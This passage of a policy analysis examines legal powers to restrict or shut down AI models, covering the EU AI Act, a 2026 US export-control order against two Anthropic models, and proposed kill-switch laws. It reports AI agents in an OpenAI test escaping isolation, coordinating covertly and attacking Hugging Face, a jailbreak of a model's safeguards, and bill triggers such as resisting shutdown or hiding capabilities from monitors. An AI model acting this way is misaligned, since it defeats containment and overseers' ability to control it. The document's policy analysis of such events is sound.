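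Oddly, Article 93 sets looser conditions for harsher measures. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the EU as a whole, but a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU rule of proportionality still applies, but a company or a judge would find it easier to test a specific finding than proportionality. The Act also sets no expiry date for restrictions and provides no compensation for customers who lose a model they depend on.

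Developers have more procedural protection than customers. Article 94 applies a rule from EU product safety law, under which the authority must give its reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This closely resembles the sequence in Kadi's case, though the Act does not define "promptly".

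Companies have more detailed rights when the Commission wants to impose a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers access to the Commission's file, written observations on its preliminary findings and the protection of confidential information. Similar access to the evidence would be sensible when the Commission takes a company's model off the market, since that could easily cost the company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), considers an order to stop using a system a bigger risk than a fine.

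Outsiders can report problems only through certain channels. People who work with a model's provider can report a danger anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint about its provider. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a hospital patient or a website owner harmed by a model has no formal way to ask the AI Office to enforce those duties.

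### First uses in 2026

The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Its recipients, whom the Commission did not name, included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

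The requests followed a summer of incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that an association of small technology companies complained that Europe's response to the break-in had been "silence". On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should get their models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall.

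### Whether the EU could act within hours

The broadcaster ban took five days from the start of the invasion, when member governments largely agreed and anyone could watch the evidence. Sanctions of this kind also need a unanimous vote and a foreign policy purpose, which would be hard to show after an accident at an AI company. Using Article 36 would probably take several days, because the board must vote, the Commission must write a decision and the company must work out a response. Under the internal market law, a single compulsory request for information could take weeks.

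The AI Act is the only one of these laws that might work within hours, since Article 94 allows urgent action without a prior hearing. The Commission would still need to know which model to restrict, and an outside regulator could hardly have traced the Hugging Face break-in faster than OpenAI did. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). These should improve its evidence, but thorough testing takes time, so in the first hours it would have to rely mainly on what the developer or another government told it.

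Withdrawing a model from the European market may also fail to stop the system causing the harm. It would not have stopped the agents that OpenAI was testing internally. A developer could block European customers while the same model kept running in an American data centre. If thieves had copied the weights, an order to the developer would not stop them from running the copy, and recalling a model whose weights anyone can download is close to impossible. Article 93 applies to the provider of a model, so it gives the Commission no power over a data centre that runs one.

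These limits matter less for a slower danger, such as a widely used model that turns out to help attackers. The Commission could restrict the model after a few days of investigation, and the developer would have a fair chance to reply. For a faster danger, the EU would need a separate provisional order that named the data centres as well as the developer. The order would lapse after two or three days unless the Commission had published its evidence and heard from the companies. Having an official on call with authority to sign the order would probably speed up the EU's response more than a larger fine would.

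## The June 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and that evening Anthropic switched both off for everyone worldwide. The EU's AI Act has produced nothing comparable so far. Commerce acted quickly and lifted the order within three weeks. But the order was a private letter that gave no reasons and had no end date, and it relied on an export law poorly suited to ordinary chatbot use. Other developers also saw what could happen to them, so it is hard to call their later agreements with the government fully voluntary.

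### From the executive order to the restoration

Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

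The executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covered only the section that set up the framework. Another clause left agencies' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce did not violate the executive order when it used export law.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. The public could use Fable 5, which has safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards.

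Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

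Lutnick's letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans at home. But the restriction took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking every user outside the United States would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country, such as a French student in Ohio. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It risked a penalty for every foreigner it failed to block, but none for blocking an American. A few days' notice might have allowed a narrower cutoff, though with less privacy for users. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to Mondaq.

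The shutdown also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to protect networks, including some in allied countries. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use it again. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Some of this extended existing work. But the promises about future models went far beyond fixing one flaw, and Anthropic negotiated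 them in private while its main product was offline.

### How a letter can bind one company

Commerce's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules. It usually controls a product by adding it to a published list.

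An "is informed" letter is quicker. BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public rules have often followed. The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls its breadth unprecedented because it put the models off limits to foreign nationals everywhere, including inside the United States.

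Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for this concern, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners. Concern about Chinese military intelligence does not clearly explain why a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

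The second ground, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, concerns emerging technology. It expressly allows the government to impose an interim control by informing one person that a licence is required. However, it applies to technology identified as essential to national security through an interagency process that must include a public comment period. It is unclear whether AI models had ever been through this process.

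According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. That answer may be enough for the military-intelligence ground, but it is hard to reconcile with section 4817 unless agencies had identified the technology earlier.

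### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if Commerce can control AI models, Lutnick's letter also depended on treating the use of a model as an export. When someone asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the server that runs it, and only the answer reaches the user.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An American engineer who shows a foreign colleague controlled designs may therefore need a licence, even though nothing crosses a border. The foreign staff at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights probably fell under this rule. One drawback of applying it to them was that some of the people barred from the models may have been needed to fix the flaw.

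Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's answer to an ordinary user does not release the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown points out that these opinions are still on the BIS website. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

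Commerce has two possible replies. One is about distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation resembles slowly reconstructing source code from object code, which the rules do not treat as a release.

The better reply is that the models' answers may themselves be controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. The user does receive those instructions, and they are what makes the model dangerous. This argument would support an order to block such answers, or perhaps all foreign use if the filters did not work. But Lutnick's letter named the models without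 identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. A lawyer in Toronto who used Fable to summarise a contract received nothing that export law controls.

Export law therefore seems to fit model weights well, dangerous answers plausibly, and ordinary use poorly. Rozenshtein was somewhat more generous, calling the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before Lutnick's letter became public. Commerce could instead have tried a published list entry, like the one for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May. Emergency economic powers would not have been much safer legally, because they exempt "informational materials".

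### What a court could review

People who think a federal agency has acted unreasonably can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code exempts export control from most of that act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. A court therefore cannot set aside an "is informed" letter merely because the evidence was thin or the reasoning poor.

Two kinds of challenge remain, according to the lawyer Vivian Dong's *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), an article about a different dispute. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and they can stop an agency that plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The test for the second kind is hard to meet. Dong writes that the plaintiffs in two earlier cases failed to identify such a prohibition. When the delivery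 company FedEx argued in 2019 that the export rules went beyond the Act, Commerce replied that the court had no jurisdiction to consider the point, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020).

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with programmers in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to cancel it. Legion argued, among other things, that Fable and its answers are informational materials. The Harvard essay describes the exemption for such materials as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. But section 4817 forbids interim controls on technology that the exemption covers, so that section may contain the specific prohibition Legion needs. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a book or a machine, and Commerce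 could still rely on its military-intelligence ground.

The case may never get that far, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts often dismiss a challenge once there is no order left to cancel. As with the shutdowns in Delhi, an order can end before a judge has time to examine it. The letter also included nothing for customers who had lost money. Companies can turn to the courts, despite the Cato Institute's claim that they have no way to do so, but a company that wants its product back next week has a strong reason to negotiate instead. If it does, no court rules on whether the government had the power to issue the order.

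### How serious the flaw was

The government has presented the order as a reluctant choice. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and he compared the result to an operable cyber weapon. By his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, officials asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and Anthropic refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its product before safety. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council.

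Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that night, the company said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and that the vulnerabilities it had seen Fable find were minor and already known. After two more weeks of work, some of it with Amazon, Anthropic reported that weaker models such as GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

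Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its account is far more specific than anything the government has published. If that account is right, the order did almost nothing about the flaw that prompted it, because an attacker could have switched to a weaker model that was still online. In the cost test for suspension orders, the share of the loss that the order prevented would be close to zero.

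The government has a stronger argument about the abilities that the safeguards were still blocking. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is built on the same model. One successful bypass is some evidence that others exist. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, though nobody had by the end of June. An official who waited for proof of one might have acted too late. But this reasoning applies to any powerful model that relies on imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic argued that applying it would stop nearly all new releases.

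It is also unclear how much analysis the government did. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. This is a good reason to publish the June evaluation, although it does not prove that the evaluation was wrong.

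A milder order might have worked. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send everything related to cybersecurity to the older model until the new filter was ready, which would have left most other uses alone. Officials may have doubted that a filter someone had just bypassed could enforce such a rule. But the Siracusa Principles would require considering milder measures, and Lutnick's letter contained no sign that he had considered this one or any other.

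### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Many people suspected another motive, because the government had been in open conflict with Anthropic since the winter. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and it feared that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

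On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

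The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). It found that the measures punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids, and that the government should have given the company a hearing first. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, but the government later conceded that Anthropic could not. Days after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and telling the company that they were "very close".

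The court also held that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond the statute. Those findings rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not have sought them against the export order. It could have raised only the constitutional claims, and retaliation is hard to prove when the official does not have to give reasons.

The evidence that Commerce was retaliating is weaker. Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Commerce had a specific report from an outside company, negotiated with Anthropic almost daily, and lifted the order in 18 days. Within two weeks the government had also asked Anthropic's main competitor to hold back a model. A hasty, bad decision seems more likely than revenge, but Commerce could have made the suspicion easier to dismiss by explaining its reasons.

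### Voluntary commitments after the order

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. No public order required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen the government's order take Anthropic's Mythos 5 offline.

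Kessler was fairly open about this connection. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

The government reportedly finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to provide information about it in early November.

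On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, adding to their earlier voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) The White House set deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

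Critics on both left and right call the result licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the June executive order, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House AI task force, who also wrote the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute objects to this remark, pointing out that no published threshold defines when a company has broken its promises and that nobody has said which agency would decide.

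The charge seems largely fair for companies with the most capable models. Few would risk releasing a product worth billions of dollars without permission, even though they may legally do so and the government would have to write another letter, and perhaps defend it in court, to stop them. In some respects the arrangement is worse for them than licensing, because an ordinary licensing law would set out what an applicant must prove, how long the agency has to answer and where to appeal. The arrangement may also discourage companies from reporting safety problems. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product in which Amazon had invested, so the next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell anyone.

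### Proposals for a statutory process

Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models, but he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The case for flexibility is that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. A statute that named particular tests could be out of date within months, and a developer might train its model to pass those tests. Commerce can send a letter the same day and revise it as the facts change. In June, it restored access in stages as it became satisfied with the safeguards. Publishing exactly what triggers an order could also help attackers find weaknesses.

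The Atlantic Council proposes that the government keep an emergency power but have to justify each use. It wants the Commerce Department to publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then write the criteria into law. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict one only after CAISI issued a written finding. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

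If the evaluator had been separate from the enforcer, Commerce would have had to write down its evidence in June. CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director to do the job. The Atlantic Council also worries that companies would stop sharing information with CAISI if it could lead to a shutdown, so it would not base the threshold for a review on what they volunteer. Requiring the finding to show "broad, ongoing harm" seems wrong for a fast emergency, because the government could not act on a grave flaw that nobody had yet exploited. The 30-day limit also seems too long, and would have made no difference to the Fable order, which ended sooner. A first limit of a few days, with the written finding due before any extension, would have tested the government's case while the model was still offline.

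Rozenshtein also thinks Congress must set standards and a defined process if the government is to switch frontier models on and off. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, which also published his essay, describes how much of the present arrangement remains unsettled. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would create a separate shutdown power.

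Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a mandatory system two days before Lutnick's letter arrived. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need an independent audit before release. The auditors would assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated research in dangerous fields, and loss of control. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026), suspected a market leader of trying to "freeze the market". Expensive audits could well do that, although a high computing threshold would spare most small companies.

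Officials would still need an emergency power if models were audited before release. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, yet the order based on Amazon's bypass came only three days after the launch. But an audit would give officials a record of what the model could do and how its safeguards worked, so they could judge a new flaw within hours without relying on the word of the developer or a competitor. The government's wish for flexibility is a good reason to let an official act first on incomplete evidence, but it does not justify keeping the evidence private after the company has repaired the flaw.

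## Proposed AI shutdown laws in Congress, California and the United Kingdom

Soon after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the platform Hugging Face. The break-in strengthened calls for laws letting officials order a company to switch off a dangerous AI system. A bill in Congress, a report to the governor of California and an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill propose such a power, but none appears to have become law. California's proposal has the best safeguards, though it is only an outline so far. The American bill and the British amendment set no end date for an order, and both might not have covered the break-in.

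### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. About 700 of them then carried out the attack. OpenAI did not discover it until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four organisations filed against leading AI companies in November.

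The complaint lists other incidents that became known over the following months: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote counts. It also cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of similar events. A shutdown law has to distinguish an incident like the bypassed paywall from one like the coordinated attack, and officials may have to do so before they know much about either.

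A shutdown power may not have helped in July. OpenAI could have stopped its own agents, and presumably would have if it had known what they were doing. A government order helps only when a company refuses to act or when officials know of a danger the company has missed. Faster detection and reporting would probably have helped more.

The break-in nevertheless changed the politics. In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). California's governor ordered a review in September, and members of the House of Lords cited the break-in in support of their own amendments.

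### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. This criticism seems unfair because the text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

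The bill applies to companies that operate a large AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

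The revenue test could leave out some of the models that matter most. Read literally, it counts only what a company earned last year from the technology in question, so a model released in June would not be covered until at least the following January. The drafters presumably meant revenue from all of a company's large models. Even then, a well-funded start-up could release a dangerous first model and stay outside the law, unless the department had changed the definition in time.

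Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, which is far too slow for an emergency.

### The four triggers

The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

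1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

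The second trigger is too demanding for an emergency, because officials would have to wait until the deaths or damage had occurred. The fourth could be far too easy to meet, since it requires no harm. An agent that deleted a file to finish a task faster might qualify. All four triggers also require an incident to have already happened. If officials learned that a model could help someone poison a water supply, they could not use the bill until something went wrong. A better trigger would require evidence that serious harm was likely soon, along with either unintended behaviour or a proven dangerous ability.

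A loose trigger produces false alarms. Suppose that officials hear of 1,000 incidents a year that meet the definition, and that two of them would each lead to a $10 billion disaster without intervention. If officials recognise both and misjudge only 3% of the rest, they will issue about 32 orders, of which 30 are unnecessary. Each order then has about a 6% chance of being needed. If a suspension prevents half of the loss, its expected benefit is 0.0625 × $10 billion × 0.5, or about $310 million. If a suspension order costs $40 million a day, as in the earlier example, it would be worth making for up to seven days.

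So frequent false alarms are a good reason to keep shutdown orders short, but they don't by themselves rule out a shutdown power. They also make the case for that power depend heavily on how bad the disasters would be. If each disaster would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the expected benefit would fall to $31 million, and even a one-day order would fail the cost-benefit test.

### What the secretary could order

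Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify. Keeping the weights is valuable because it makes the order reversible and leaves evidence for a later review.

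Lieu and Moran present this range of measures as the bill's main protection against overreaction. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the government's tools would match the severity of the incident. That would improve on the all-or-nothing June order.

The bill uses "proportionate" in a narrower sense than human rights law does. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the harm that the order itself would cause is not considered. A hospital that relied on the model to schedule operations might receive a notice, but it could not claim an exemption. The department has to consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only when it writes general rules about what companies must be able to do. Moving that duty into the section on emergency orders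 would be a small change that would greatly benefit people who depend on a model.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger fine would be about 15 times the daily AI income of a company that only just met the revenue threshold. A company that earned $50 billion a year would make $20 million in about three and a half hours, so the largest companies could afford to disobey, at least for a while. The attorney general could also sue, and a court order would probably worry these companies more than the fine.

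### How a company could challenge an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The appeal could therefore take a week, and the same official who signed the order would decide it, possibly without giving written reasons. It might correct an honest mistake, but it would do little against a stubborn or politically motivated official.

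The stronger check is court review of the order, which a company could seek from the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days. The bill's text does not require the company to wait for the secretary's answer first. Unlike export control law, the bill does not exempt its orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judges could presumably set aside an order based on thin evidence. Anthropic had no such option in June. Federal appeals courts can normally also grant a stay, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, so a short order could end before the judges considered it, as happened in Delhi.

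Users would have no right to use either route and could not ask for an exemption. The bill offers no compensation. The secretary would have to send Congress a report on each order, with no deadline, and Congress would not vote on it.

The most serious gap is that an order has no end date. The secretary would not have to renew it, or lift it once the danger had passed. Even the National Emergencies Act makes a president renew an emergency every year. The Cato Institute has proposed limits on state governors' emergency powers that would also suit this bill. Each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence, and a company's internal warning could not justify an emergency unless someone independent had examined it. A vote in Congress every few days would be impractical for a measure against one company, but the bill could still require new evidence and have the order lapse without it.

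### Whether the bill would have covered June and July

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June order against Anthropic, but the bill's text gives reasons to doubt both claims.

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is useful because companies would have a reason to test less if a dangerous test result could lead to a shutdown.

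In July, however, the agents were taking part in a test. OpenAI could argue that the test was still running when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, does not have to happen in a controlled environment. The government could reply that the agents left the test when they left the test environment, since nobody had arranged for them to attack another company's working systems. The government's reading seems better, since OpenAI's would let a company escape the law because its containment had failed.

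Still, a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would have a strong reason to argue that the exclusion applied, and a court would have to decide during the emergency. One added sentence could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects people or computers outside the test. That sentence would not cover the earlier days when the agents were only messaging one another, which was the best time to stop them.

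The secretary would also have had trouble identifying a covered incident to justify the June order. That order followed a bypass of a model's safeguards, and nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model acting on its own goals. The bill also leaves export control law unchanged, so Commerce could avoid the new rules by sending another letter like the one in June, much as British ministers avoided the Civil Contingencies Act during Covid-19. A shutdown law would protect companies and their users much better if it were the government's only way to order an AI model offline, or if the same limits applied to every other way.

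### Free speech, politics and competition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a mandatory kill switch for any communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". According to the magazine, backers of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly because of concerns about speech.

The triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act offer some protection here because they concern what a system does, not the opinions it expresses. A model that criticised the president would not meet any of them. The power over individual users is more worrying. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, an order could include such suspensions if they were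 proportionate to the incident. A journalist or campaigner who lost an account would have no right under the bill to challenge the decision. The drafters could limit this power to accounts connected with the incident.

Political misuse is a realistic danger because the president appoints the secretary and both officials the secretary must consult. In August a federal court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Lieu's best reply is that the government can already take models offline, as it did in June, and that a law with "clear authority and process" is better than an improvised order. This is partly persuasive, but it depends on officials using the new process even when an older power gives them more freedom.

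Thierer also predicts that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard, and that the rules would put American developers at a disadvantage. He compares them with the drone rules that, in his view, let China dominate the drone market. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, disagrees, arguing that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding uses. Neither man offers much evidence. Having an off switch probably costs the developer of a hosted model little, since Anthropic was able to cut off all its users within hours in June. The risk of receiving an order is more likely to affect investment, depending on how clear the triggers are.

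Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Voters could support that requirement without wanting a cabinet secretary to have the power to order a shutdown.

The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives now lists the bill as H.R. 9917, and it appears to have gone no further than its introduction. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, as all unfinished bills do. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

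### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch, outside audits and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. They must report only when there are deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, so the law would not have required reports of most of the summer's incidents.

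On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise whether several changes were feasible, including a kill switch whose reliability an independent organisation would keep checking. The agency consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts, and published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on the deadline.

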